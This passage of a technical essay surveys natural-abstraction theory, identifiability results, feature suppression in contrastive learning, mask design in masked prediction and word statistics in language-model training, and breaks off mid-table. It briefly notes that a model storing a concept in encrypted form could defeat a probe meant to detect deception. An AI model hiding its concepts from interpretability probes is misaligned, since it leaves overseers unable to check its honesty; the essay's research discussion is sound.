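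The bias of a coin comes close to meeting both conditions. Let $X_1$ be the first 500 flips of the coin and $X_2$ the next 500. For someone who doesn't know the bias, seeing 350 heads in the first half makes roughly 350 heads likely in the second. Someone who knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time learns nothing about the second half from the first, so the bias mediates between them. The bias is also nearly redundant, because the share of heads in either half estimates it with a standard error of at most $\sqrt{0.25/500} \approx 0.022$.

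Most interesting cases are approximate in this way, and the theory has error bounds for them. Wentworth and Lorell considered two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and asked whether most flips in the first batch were heads. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer, compared with 1 bit for a 50/50 guess. Their theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

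In the exact case, their result is that Alice can guarantee a translation from Bob's latent to hers if and only if hers is natural. The proof in one direction is short. Alice can compute her latent from either half of the flips, by calculations $f_1$ and $f_2$ that always agree. Bob's latent explains everything the halves have in common, so once it is fixed, the two calculations are independent. Independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so Bob's latent fixes Alice's:

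$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) = I(f_1(X_1); f_2(X_2) \mid \Lambda_B) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda_B) = 0$$

where $I$ is shared information. For the other direction, Bob might use the whole first half as his latent. That is a legitimate mediator, since someone who has memorised the first half has nothing left to learn about it from the second. He might equally use the second half. Alice's latent can be a function of his in both cases only if she can compute it from either half.

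If the coin is flipped twice instead of 1,000 times, the flips have no exact natural latent. The bias still mediates between the flips, but one flip reveals little about it. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, one flip reduces the standard deviation of Alice's estimate only from 0.29 to 0.24. Bob could use the result of the first flip as his latent instead of the bias. He and Alice would make identical predictions, but neither could work out the other's latent. So whether a quantity is a natural latent depends on how much of the world each part contains.

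Two random crops of the cow photograph both show the colour of the field, but one of them may miss the cow. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a redundant quantity is the colour of a bicycle, which a viewer can tell from any small patch of its frame. The pixel histograms that let SimCLR match crops without recognising objects are redundant in the same way. By the same theorem, if the two crops have a natural latent, it must determine every redundant quantity, including the colour of the field, so a natural latent can include shortcuts.

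The theorem shows only that natural latents translate, so it also leaves open whether a predictor will use them. Wentworth and Lorell give a more intuitive argument for convergence. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what the parts share, so a system that can pass along only limited information should tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from each part, so a system that must work with unreliable inputs should tend to track it. Masked prediction creates some of both pressures, because the network has a limited representation and any patch may be masked. But the contrastive models with too few outputs in the previous section also had limited room, and they kept the features with the most variance.

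### What a perfect fit must recover

Researchers on identifiability ask a related question: if a model fits unlimited data perfectly, how much freedom is left in its representation? Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models of the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

Here $f$ turns the context $x$ into $M$ numbers, and $g$ does the same for each candidate answer $y$. The family includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and some contrastive models. Suppose two such models give the same probabilities after "The cow is eating the". Their ratios of the probability of "grass" to that of "hay" are then equal as well, and taking logarithms removes the denominators:

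$$\big(g(\text{grass}) - g(\text{hay})\big)^\top f(x) = \big(g'(\text{grass}) - g'(\text{hay})\big)^\top f'(x)$$

With $M$ sufficiently varied comparisons of this kind, the equations imply that $f'(x) = A f(x)$ for some invertible matrix $A$. A classifier needs at least $M + 1$ classes to provide these comparisons, and a language model can use its whole vocabulary.

Linear probes can therefore read the same features from both models. But $A$ may stretch some directions and shrink others, so a different feature may dominate in each model, as in the earlier table of photographs. The theorem also does not show that either model has learned human concepts, since both may have learned the same shortcut. Real models never make exactly the same predictions, but in Roeder and colleagues' experiments, representations came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training.

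*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a smooth, reversible process turns a list of hidden factors into each image. It also assumes that the random alterations made during training change some of these factors, called the style, and leave the others, called the content, unchanged. The paper proves that, under further technical conditions, contrastive learning recovers the content up to an invertible transformation and leaves out the style. This is true even when the style depends on the content, as the colour of the ground may depend on the animal.

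Whoever chooses the alterations therefore decides what counts as content. If cropping sometimes removes the cow but every alteration preserves the fence and the time of day, then the fence and the time of day count as content and the cow does not. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the alterations is arguably a weak form of supervision, and they cite an earlier proof that the factors cannot be recovered in general without some extra assumption or information. The transformation may also mix the content factors, so a linear probe could fail to find the animal even when the representation determines it completely.

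This result need not conflict with Xue and colleagues' proof that contrastive learning can discard class information, because the assumptions differ. Their models either have too few outputs to represent every shared feature or learn from alterations that obscure the class. In the second case, the class would not be content in von Kügelgen's sense.

Later papers address concepts more directly. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, show how to identify hidden concepts by comparing classes of data, without assuming a particular type of concept or a particular formula for how the data arise. When the classes differ too little to identify every concept, they can still give guarantees for some of them. For next-token prediction, *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a representation that is approximately a linear mixture of terms, one for each concept.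 Each term gives the log probabilities of that concept's possible values, such as past or present tense, given the context.

| Result | Main assumptions | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth and Lorell | Same predictions; an agreed split of the observations; latents that explain everything the parts share | Convergence |
| Roeder and colleagues | Same predictions; unlimited data; enough varied answers to compare | Convergence between models of one family |
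| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Continuous factors; smooth, reversible image formation; alterations that never touch the content | Human-compatibility, if people chose alterations that preserve their concepts |
| Zheng et al. | Classes that differ enough in their concepts | Human-compatibility, if the hidden concepts are human ones |
| *Concept Component Analysis* | Text that arises from discrete variables with human meanings | Human-compatibility, by assumption |

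The last assumption is more reasonable for text than for photographs, because people choose words with tense and topic in mind. Still, a paper that assumes human-interpretable variables cannot be evidence that the true variables are human-interpretable.

### From perfect predictors to trained networks

Roeder and colleagues' theorem and the natural latents theorem apply to models that make the same predictions, but models with equal loss can make different predictions. Xue and colleagues' small model could encode either the background or the animal at the same loss. The two versions differ in which photographs they treat as similar, so neither theorem applies to them, and the training procedure determines which version the model learns. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that no theorem yet shows that any training or selection process leads to natural abstractions. A reader who reviewed their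 essay added that the theory needs to consider which abstractions a mind can learn from a realistic amount of data and computation. Work on simplicity bias addresses this kind of question.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that these theories describe what information a model contains but not how it is stored. Bob's model might store the coin's bias in encrypted form. Mathematically, Alice's latent would still be a function of his, but nobody could compute it in practice. A probe couldn't detect deception if the concept were stored like that. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap. Roeder and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem for the models it covers, because a linear map is easy to compute.

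Their objection about the choice of variables is harder to resolve. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line's zero point, for example at 3 and 5, or at −5 and −3. Either position reveals the side, so that information is redundant. Physicists could also describe the pair by its midpoint, which is 4 or −4, and the distance between the particles, which is 2 in both cases. Only the midpoint then reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which rules out descriptions that mix distant places. One of the critics answered that a centre of mass is a reasonable way to describe many particles.

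The 2025 theorem doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to split the observations. In pretraining, the designers choose the split. SimCLR uses two crops of an image, a masked autoencoder uses hidden and visible patches, and a language model uses the next token and its context. Each split can have a different natural latent, so which abstractions a set of photographs contains depends partly on the training task. The 2025 theorem's error bounds apply to finite data, which answers another of the 2023 objections, that the earlier results concerned only infinite limits.

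It also treats everything that the parts share as a single latent, which combines the animal, the grass and the light in a photograph, whereas people treat them as separate concepts. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) describes a theory by Sam Eisenstat that separates them. It imagines clerks who keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and who must fetch every notebook relevant to a visitor's questions. To fetch as little as possible, they should put facts common to several questions in a shared notebook. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly optimal ways of organising the notebooks will contain approximately equivalent variables. The theory still assumes that both organisers start with the same questions, and *Condensation and Relevance* notes that natural latents need a similar starting agreement.

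Demski contrasts this with pure compression, whose best result may be an incomprehensible mess. Next-token prediction rewards short codes for text and does not penalise fetching the wrong notebook. So even if a language model found the shortest description of its training data, as in Marty and colleagues' idealised account, its internal variables might not correspond to separate concepts.

### Is "fairness" as natural as "tree"?

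Some human concepts probably fit the hypothesis better than others. In the discussion under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth imagined that everything on Earth except one tree was destroyed. Most of the tree's DNA would then carry no information about anything far away. In a world full of related trees, a person can learn a great deal about the others by studying one, which is roughly what redundancy requires.

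Even an animal or a plant does not meet the exact conditions at every scale. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an online essay on the theory, pointed out that a single atom is not enough to tell a dog from a cat. Wentworth agreed that this was an open problem. A natural fix would be to require that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms be enough to identify the animal. But he noted that the simple version of this condition fails, because contrived codes can satisfy it even when no single part carries any information.

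Another commenter on Wentworth's 2021 essay expected concepts like fairness or "justice" to be worse candidates for shared concepts than "tree", because what people mean by them probably depends on inherited social instincts, which evolution shaped through a long series of accidents. A mind without those instincts could study the physical world for a long time without arriving at such a concept. But the commenter added that if influential agents use a concept, it becomes useful for predicting what they do. Courts, contracts and newspapers refer to fairness, so learning how people use the word should help a model predict text.

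It is less clear what a model would learn about fairness. Suppose the elders of a village settle 1,000 disputes about sharing a harvest, and always share by need. You can infer this rule from either half of their decisions, and it explains what the two halves have in common, so it is a natural latent, like the coin's bias. If a second village shares by contribution, its rule is a different natural latent. A model could predict both villages' decisions without having a single variable for what its developers mean by "fair".

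People can differ in this way even about the physical world. A third commenter on the essay gave the example of traditional Polynesian sailors, who track their progress against a reference island, sometimes an imaginary one, whose direction they follow by the stars. The sailors found modern maps very hard to understand, and anthropologists found the sailors' method just as hard. Wentworth thinks that minds may use different natural abstractions, just as people who have never seen snow lack the concept of it. But he thinks these abstractions are distinct enough that a few examples can show which one somebody means. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that no theorem yet supports this second claim.

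Distinctness may be especially hard to achieve for values. A reader of the essay on natural latents noted that if "good" is a natural abstraction, then so is "seems good but is actually bad". A developer who searches a model for the first has to separate it from every mixture of the two, the same difficulty as separating honesty from what a typical reader would accept as true. "Alignment by default", the hope that ordinary predictive training will yield a usable concept of human values, also depends on solving this problem. According to AISafety.info, a site that introduces AI safety, any specific moral outlook, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction, but it is more plausible that some of the things people's values refer to are natural. A model might then share its developers' concepts of a person and an injury but weigh injuries quite differently.

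## Experiments that plant competing features in images

The theories are hard to test on ordinary photographs, which contain many features that each carry an unknown amount of information. Researchers can avoid this problem by building images around two features they choose, such as a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. They train a network on the images without labels, freeze it, and fit a linear probe for each feature. Then they change the strength of the first feature and repeat the procedure. If the probe for the second feature succeeds only when the first is weak, the first was suppressing it.

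Shortcuts had already appeared in older kinds of unlabelled training. Before contrastive learning became standard, researchers trained networks on puzzles, such as reordering the shuffled pieces of a photograph or identifying a photograph's angle of rotation. A network could solve a jigsaw by continuing lines and colours across the edges of the pieces, without recognising the object. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) mentions one early countermeasure, a second network that altered the images to make these puzzles harder. Its developers reported that it could prevent pixel-level shortcuts. But the strength of a shortcut is difficult to measure or vary in natural images.

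### Digits, photographs and random bits

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) built three kinds of images whose features they could control, and trained SimCLR on them.

For one set of images, they used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by object. They copied a handwritten digit onto nine fixed places in each photograph, then cropped the result and distorted its colours. They varied how many different digit images they used. If every photograph carries the same digit image, it doesn't help the network match crops from the same photograph, but with thousands of different ones, the digit image almost identifies the photograph. As they used more digit images, the probe for digits became more accurate and the probe for objects became far less accurate. The number of digit images made little difference to a network trained on object labels,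 so the objects were still easy enough to see. Changing the batch size or adding output layers hardly affected the tradeoff.

Each image in another set had two digits on an empty canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. The table shows how accurately a linear probe classified the small digit.

| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Training with labels |
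|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| 40 pixels | 98.3% | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| 70 pixels | 19.8% | 74.5% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 39.9% | 99.0% |

An untrained network scores 16.5% on this test, so at a temperature of 0.2 SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit once the large one was 70 pixels wide. Its accuracy on the large digit stayed at about 99% throughout. Most of the drop in accuracy on the small digit came as the large digit grew from 50 to 60 pixels wide, or from about six to nine times the small digit's area. This resembles the cutoff in Xue and colleagues' linear model, which either keeps a feature or drops it entirely.

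In Chen, Luo and Li's experiments, a small digit disappeared from SimCLR's representation only when the image also contained a much larger object. When they scattered eight digits of equal size over the canvas, SimCLR still reached 98.9%, the same as with a single digit.

The remaining set consisted of ordinary images with extra channels alongside red, green and blue. Each extra channel held one random bit, repeated at every pixel. The crops and colour distortions did not change these channels, so both views of an image carried the same bits. Adding a few bits sharply reduced how much a probe could recover about the picture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, fewer than 15 bits made the network ignore the picture completely. Other contrastive losses and larger batches did not prevent this.

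### Why a few bits are enough

Some arithmetic shows how such a small amount of information can replace a whole picture. A batch of 1,024 images gives each view one match and 2,046 distractors. Suppose every image carries $k$ random bits and the network uses nothing else. If $m$ other images happen to have the same bits, the network has to guess between the match and two views of each lookalike. On average,

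$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\,\log(1 + 2m), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,m = \frac{1023}{2^k}$$

| Shared bits | Average number of lookalike images | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 7.62 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.16 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Ten planted bits remove almost nine-tenths of the loss. After that, recognising the object in the picture only helps to distinguish an image from the occasional other image with the same bits, so training does little to teach the model to recognise objects. A larger batch contains more of these matches, but each doubling of its size offsets only one more bit. As Chen, Luo and Li point out, offsetting 30 bits would take a batch of more than a billion images, which is more than most datasets contain.

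The calculation assumes that a network can give zero weight to any distractor with different bits. SimCLR can't quite do this, because its cosine similarity has a limited range. At a temperature of 0.2, a distractor at right angles to the view still has $e^{-5}$, or 1/148, of the weight of a perfect match. If all 2,046 distractors were at right angles, they would leave a loss of about 2.7, and learning more about the picture would barely reduce it. At a temperature of 0.05, the relative weight falls to $e^{-20}$, or about one in 485 million, so nearly all of the remaining loss comes from distractors very similar to the view. This may partly explain why the small digit survived longer at the lower temperature. With random bits on CIFAR-10, however, a lower temperature helped only slightly, and it made the representation worse when there were no added bits.

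A network cannot minimize a reconstruction loss by learning only the random bits, as it can with a contrastive loss. A variational autoencoder, for example, has to restore the whole image from a short, slightly noisy code. The random bits do not show where the strokes of a handwritten digit belong, so the pixel error stays high until the network learns about the digit as well. Chen, Luo and Li found that the added bits harmed a variational autoencoder much less than they harmed contrastive networks of the same size.

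In preliminary tests, the added bits also made BYOL perform worse. BYOL only pulls matching views together and has no distractors to run out of, so the arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation. It may be enough that the bits are easy to learn and always identical in the two views.

### Equally good solutions

A network that recorded both the bits and the picture would match views at least as well as one that recorded only the bits. Robinson and colleagues proved that it need not do any better, even with unlimited distractors. In that limit, and up to a constant, the contrastive loss becomes

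$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - f(x^+)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

where $f$ gives each view a position on a sphere, $x$ and $x^+$ are views of the same image, and $x^-$ is a view of a random one. The left-hand term is zero when matching views share a position. The right-hand term is smallest when the positions cover the sphere evenly.

In a hypothetical dataset, each picture shows an arrow with a random hue from a colour wheel and a random direction. One encoder places the pictures on a circle according to hue alone, and another according to direction alone. Both give matching views the same position and cover the circle evenly, so both reach the lowest possible loss. Adding more distractors keeps the losses equal, because a continuous hue, unlike ten random bits, can distinguish any number of pictures.

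The proof assumes that features are independent and uniformly distributed, which natural features rarely are. But it shows that suppression can occur even when training isn't stopped too early. Something other than the loss must then determine which of the encoders training produces, such as the bias toward small weights in Xue and colleagues' theorem.

In practice, networks usually came to rely on colour. Robinson and colleagues trained SimCLR on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten possible values for each. Across 33 networks with different training settings, those with a lower contrastive loss tended to be better at recognising colour and worse at recognising shape and texture. In seven networks trained on photographs overlaid with digits, lower loss similarly tended to go with better digit recognition and worse object recognition. These are correlations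 between runs with different settings, so they don't prove that reducing the loss in a given run would harm shape recognition. But a developer who picked the network with the lowest loss could easily end up with one that is worse at recognising shapes or objects.

When Robinson and colleagues made the matching task harder, by lowering the temperature or choosing distractors that the network already represented as similar to the image, the network learned shape and texture better but colour worse. They also proved, in an idealised setting, that if every distractor has the same colour as the image it competes with, every encoder that minimises the loss ignores colour, because colour cannot identify the match. For a network that relies on colour, the hardest distractors are images of the same colour, so concentrating on them weakens its use of colour.

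### Trying to keep both features

Robinson and colleagues tried to avoid this exchange with a method called implicit feature modification. During training they move each distractor's representation slightly towards the image it competes with, and move the match slightly away. This should weaken whatever feature the network is currently using. They average the resulting loss with the ordinary one, so that the network also has a reason to keep the feature. If $s_+$ is the similarity of the match, $s_i$ that of distractor $i$, and $\varepsilon$ the size of the shift, the modified loss simplifies to

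$$\log\Big(1 + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau} \sum_i e^{(s_i - s_+)/\tau}\Big)$$

With $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1, this is equivalent to counting every distractor about 7.4 times. The method improved the colour, shape and texture probes together at all three temperatures tested. On ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%.

A later comparison by Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), *Learning the Unlearned*, was less favourable to the method. It used the same kind of artificial shapes, and small photographs with an unrelated handwritten digit in a fourth channel. Random guessing would be correct for 10% of the photographs.

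| Training method | Shape | Texture | Colour | Photograph | Digit in fourth channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 81% | 99% | 100% | 29% | 98% |
| Implicit feature modification | 99% | 99% | 100% | 11% | 99% |
| Multistage training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 99% |

Implicit feature modification solved the problem with shapes but not the one with photographs. Judging by its formula, this may be because it gives more weight to the same distractors without adding any that share the image's digit. A digit that already separates the whole batch therefore remains a good way to find the match.

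Zhang and colleagues' multistage method, in the last row, does supply such distractors. They train a network, cluster the images by its representations, and then train another network whose distractors all come from the image's own cluster. If the clusters reflect the digits, the new network has to find something else. After several rounds, they concatenate the representations of all the networks. With five clusters per round, three rounds were enough to recover the photographs. With two clusters per round, the networks favoured digits until the fifth round, when they switched abruptly to photographs. Two rounds of five clusters produce about as many groups as between four and five rounds of two, so these results are roughly what one would expect if the clustering has to remove a certain number of bits of information about the digit before a network turns to the photograph.

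The comparison favours the multistage method because it trained for 600 passes through the data, while SimCLR trained for 200, and its representation was three times as long. The method also needs enough images in every cluster to fill a batch, so on a dataset with many competing features, the clusters might become too small before the network learned the desired feature.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, instead combine the contrastive loss with a task such as restoring missing parts of the image. They argue that simply giving the network more outputs may not help. If outputs that are always zero are added to the best solution with few outputs, which has to leave out some information, the loss stays the same and its slope is still zero. Since the lowest achievable loss barely falls beyond about 200 outputs, leaving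 such a solution would reduce the loss very little. A reconstruction loss, by contrast, is high whenever the representation lacks information about the image. Robinson and colleagues say that this remedy protects some features by harming others, and Zhang and colleagues consider that it requires too much computation for very large models.

The more recent *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* replaces SimCLR's loss with a new score. For each direction of the representation, the score compares variation between different images with variation between views of the same image, then adds up the results. Another feature can therefore still raise the score after one feature has separated every image. In a single simulation run, which used lists of two informative numbers and 16 numbers of pure noise rather than images, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 85.3% with the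 new loss and 58.0% with SimCLR. In the leukaemia application, the new loss classified 18 of 24 patients correctly and SimCLR classified 16, a difference too small to mean much.

Other work questions whether changing the loss is the right approach. The audio study *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* attributes the problem to the make-up of the data, and found that adding more data with explicit captions did not fix it. *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (2025) argues that researchers keep proposing remedies without first establishing when in training a network begins to depend on shortcuts.

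### From planted features to ordinary photographs

The planted features differ from natural ones in ways that probably exaggerate the problem. A random bit is trivial to read, remains in every crop, and is unrelated to the rest of the image. Grass is harder to recognise, sometimes falls outside a crop, and tends to appear with cows. In Bardone and colleagues' theory, a correlation like that between grass and cows could help a network learn the harder feature. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of their images are not fully realistic, and that competing features are very hard to control in realistic ones.

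The gains from the remedies also suggest that the problem is smaller in ordinary photographs. Multistage training improved accuracy by 58 percentage points on photographs with planted digits, but it improved the contrastive method MoCo-v2 by only a little more than two points on STL-10, a set of ordinary photographs. Implicit feature modification gained 0.7 points on ImageNet-100. However, STL-10 and ImageNet-100 mostly test recognition of the main object in each picture, and designers tuned the standard crops and colour distortions with such tests in mind. The networks might be losing other features that these tests don't measure.

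Li and colleagues report that contrastive networks trained on photographs of faces mainly captured ethnicity and did poorly on age and gender. A designer could try to remove the dominant feature by distorting the images, as SimCLR does with colour, but the network would then be less useful for predicting that feature.

CLIP, the image-caption model, represents a rabbit facing left and a rabbit facing right very similarly. Zhang and colleagues tested one version of CLIP on such pairs, and it correctly matched 20% of them to their descriptions. Multistage training raised the score to 32.6%. These results show that a large model trained on natural photographs can miss a difference that people notice at once. The benchmark pairs were chosen because CLIP represents them similarly, so the low score doesn't measure how often CLIP fails on ordinary images.

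Even in artificial images, the same kind of feature doesn't always suppress the others. Digits suppressed photographs in Chen, Luo and Li's experiments, but Li and colleagues discuss images in which a background object suppressed the digit. None of these experiments measured which images people find similar, so they show what training can discard but not whether it organises the remaining features as people would.

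### How the mask changes what a network learns

In masked prediction, the designer's main choice is which parts of the image to hide. Xie and Alanwar (2026) studied this choice for joint-embedding prediction in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, using natural photographs and videos instead of planted features. They mostly varied the shape of the hidden regions across 151 training runs.

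They start from what the loss rewards. Let $x_C$ be the visible part of an image, $f(x_C)$ the encoder's representation of it, and $t$ the target representation of the hidden part. If the loss is squared error, the best possible predictor still leaves an error equal to the left-hand side of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[t \mid f(x_C)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[t \mid x_C]$$

The right-hand side is the error that would remain if the predictor could see the visible patches themselves. The two sides are equal when $f(x_C)$ keeps everything in those patches that helps to predict the average target. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient, and encoding anything more does not lower the loss. If blending the colours of neighbouring patches already predicts the target as well as possible, recognising the cow will not reduce the loss further.

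The target comes from a running average of the encoder itself, which can reinforce the shortcut. If the encoder records only local colour and texture, its targets contain only local colour and texture, which are easy to predict from nearby patches.

Xie and Alanwar trained a small image model on ImageNet-100 with eight types of mask. The encoder always received 76 of an image's 196 patches, and the model predicted 92 of the others. The remaining 28 were neither given to the encoder nor predicted. They then repeated the experiment with pixels as the target. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe for the object category.

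| Shape of the hidden region | Predicting representations | Predicting pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal strips, one patch high | 40.3% | 52.9% |
| Single patches, evenly spread | 42.0% | 53.1% |
| Single patches, at random | 40.8% | 55.1% |
| Twelve small blocks | 49.1% | 59.2% |
| Four blocks | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| Two blocks | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| One block | 62.9% | 58.3% |
| Whole quarters of the image | 57.0% | 55.5% |

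The results for strips show that neither the area of the hidden region nor its connectedness explains why networks trained on four blocks scored higher than those trained on scattered patches. Each strip is one connected region, like a block, and the strips cover the same total area as the blocks. Yet networks trained on strips scored about the same as those trained on scattered patches and 24 points below those trained on four blocks. A strip is so thin that its patches usually have visible neighbours above or below. Simple algorithms that fill gaps by smooth blending, with no knowledge of objects, restored strips about as well as scattered patches, but their squared error was more than twice as large on four blocks.

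Hiding a large region only helps if enough of the image nearby is visible for the network to predict what is missing. Hiding whole quarters of the image gave worse results than hiding one to four blocks, probably because many hidden patches were then too far from anything visible. Removing whole frames from a video also leaves a large gap, but the network can fill it by copying the frames before and after. With half of each video hidden, removing whole frames gave 33.7% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for hiding the same blocks throughout the clip.

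The shape of the mask mattered much less when the network predicted pixels, with scores ranging over 6.8 points, compared with 25.1 when it predicted representations. Predicting pixels gave higher scores than predicting representations with strips, scattered patches and small blocks, but lower scores with larger regions. Even with pixel targets, four blocks scored somewhat higher than random patches. For masked autoencoders that hid 75% of each image, however, He et al. found that blocks scored 9.6 points lower than random patches on a linear probe, so the best shape may also depend on how much of the image is hidden.

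To test whether the moving target was responsible, Xie and Alanwar froze a finished encoder from a run with four blocks and trained new networks to predict its representations. They decided beforehand that a gap of at most 8 points between random and block masks would support their explanation and a gap of 15 or more would count against it.

| Target | Random patches | Four blocks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
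| Moving average of the encoder | 42.1% | 61.2% | 19.1 points |
| Frozen encoder | 67.3% | 68.8% | 1.5 points |

The result strongly suggests that poor masks hurt the encoder by worsening the targets it produces for itself. The mask may still matter in other ways, because the frozen encoder had itself learned from block masks. Nobody has yet run the opposite test, with a frozen encoder that learned from scattered patches. The experiment also used only two runs for each type of mask with the frozen target, so the true gap could be a few points larger.

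Results from mixing the two types of mask support the same explanation. When a quarter of the images had scattered masks and the rest had blocks, accuracy was 52.8%, well below the 58.4% weighted average of the separate results. The easier images, with scattered masks, may have shifted the shared targets towards local detail, so that predicting the targets for the harder images depended less on other information.

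These results come from small models, and most configurations had only two runs. They also depend on the structure of photographs, in which neighbouring patches look alike and objects cover many patches. On sound recordings, Xie and Alanwar found that four-block masks gave 52.6% accuracy and randomly scattered masks gave 64.3%, the reverse of the result for images. Sounds tend to continue over time, so even a large hole was fairly easy to fill from the moments around it, and their measure of hidden content no longer predicted which masks would work. A mask that produced recognisable concepts on one kind of data may therefore not do so on another, so someone building a model for a new kind of data has to try several masks and compare the results, usually on a test with categories that people have labelled.

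## Training experiments on text and sequences

In next-token prediction, the hidden part is always the next token, so researchers can't choose what to mask. They can still vary the text, the size of the model and the length of training to test whether a language model learns only shortcuts or learns shortcuts first and more later. For example, a model completing "The cow is eating the" can lower its loss by predicting words that are common in general, or words that often follow "the", without using the word "cow".

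### From single words to phrases

The simplest statistic of a text is how often each word occurs, followed by how often a word comes after a particular word, a particular pair of words, and so on. Earlier studies had found that a small GPT-2 model comes to match these statistics in that order, much as diffusion models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested how general this order is. The study used 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, the design behind most large language models, and the rest were Mamba and RWKV models, which read text by updating a running memory. The study compared each checkpoint's predictions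 with simple counts from the training text, for more than 110,000 words in ordinary sentences that the models had not seen.

In every kind of model, predictions correlated most with single-word frequency at first, then with counts of word pairs, and then with counts of longer sequences, up to the limit of five words. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones declined, especially in the larger models. Michaelov and colleagues also tried to reproduce the predictions from three quantities: a word's frequency, its probability according to five-word counts, and its similarity in meaning to the rest of the sentence. When frequency had its greatest influence, these explained 86% to 98% of the variation. That share then fell, most in the largest models, but stayed above half. At about the same time, the largest models started to outperform smaller ones on standard tests,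 so they had probably begun to use more complex cues.

A model's predictions can correlate with five-word counts even if the model doesn't rely on them, since someone who understood the sentence about the cow would also expect "grass". A more revealing result is that, even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the five-word counts justified. Part of this may be a sensible correction, because many five-word sequences are too rare for their counts to be reliable.

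Word frequency also remains easy to find inside finished models. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models all encode it along a single direction of their representations. In the Pythia models, this direction formed within a few thousand training steps. It can complicate the search for other statistics, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) shows by splitting the probability of a word $x_t$ after the word $x_{t-1}$ into two parts:

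$$\log p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \log p(x_t) + \mathrm{PMI}(x_t; x_{t-1})$$

The last term, pointwise mutual information, measures how much the preceding word changes a word's probability. Suppose "grass" makes up one word in 20,000 overall but one in 1,000 after "the". The equation is then −6.9 = −9.9 + 3.0. In the two models the paper examined, frequency was the easiest of these quantities to decode, and the mutual information was much harder to decode than the probability on the left side of the equation. A probe that seems to find knowledge of word pairs may therefore be detecting mostly word frequency.

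The statistics a model learns early in training can be both simple and abstract, as with broad categories of words. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on artificial languages whose words belong to broad categories with narrower ones inside them. The models treated each broad category as uniform at first and only later separated the narrower ones. Similarly, a learner of English might know that a noun comes next before knowing which kind of noun.

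### France or Brazil?

Comparing two countries by size is a more direct test, because a model can answer from the relevant fact or from a proxy for it. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, gave language models sentences that name two countries and end with "the larger country is". Brazil covers about 8.5 million square kilometres and France about 0.55 million, but France appears 211.5 million times in the text they studied and Brazil only 67.3 million times. A model that picks the more familiar name will answer France, as will a model that always picks the first name if France comes first. Guessing by familiarity is reasonable, since larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales).

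Chan and colleagues trained transformers with 163 million parameters from scratch, making two passes through about a billion tokens. Models this small did not learn from natural text to compare countries' areas, so the researchers mixed in artificial sentences stating correct comparisons. Every 200 steps, they tested the model on each pair of countries in both orders. They then fitted a simple statistical model to its choices, using the ratio of the two countries' mentions so far in training, a preference for the first or last name, and the ratio of the true areas. They measured each factor's importance by removing it and recording how much worse the statistical model predicted the language model's choices.

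| Share of comparison sentences | Choice by frequency | Choice by position | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Lasts until the end | Never appears |
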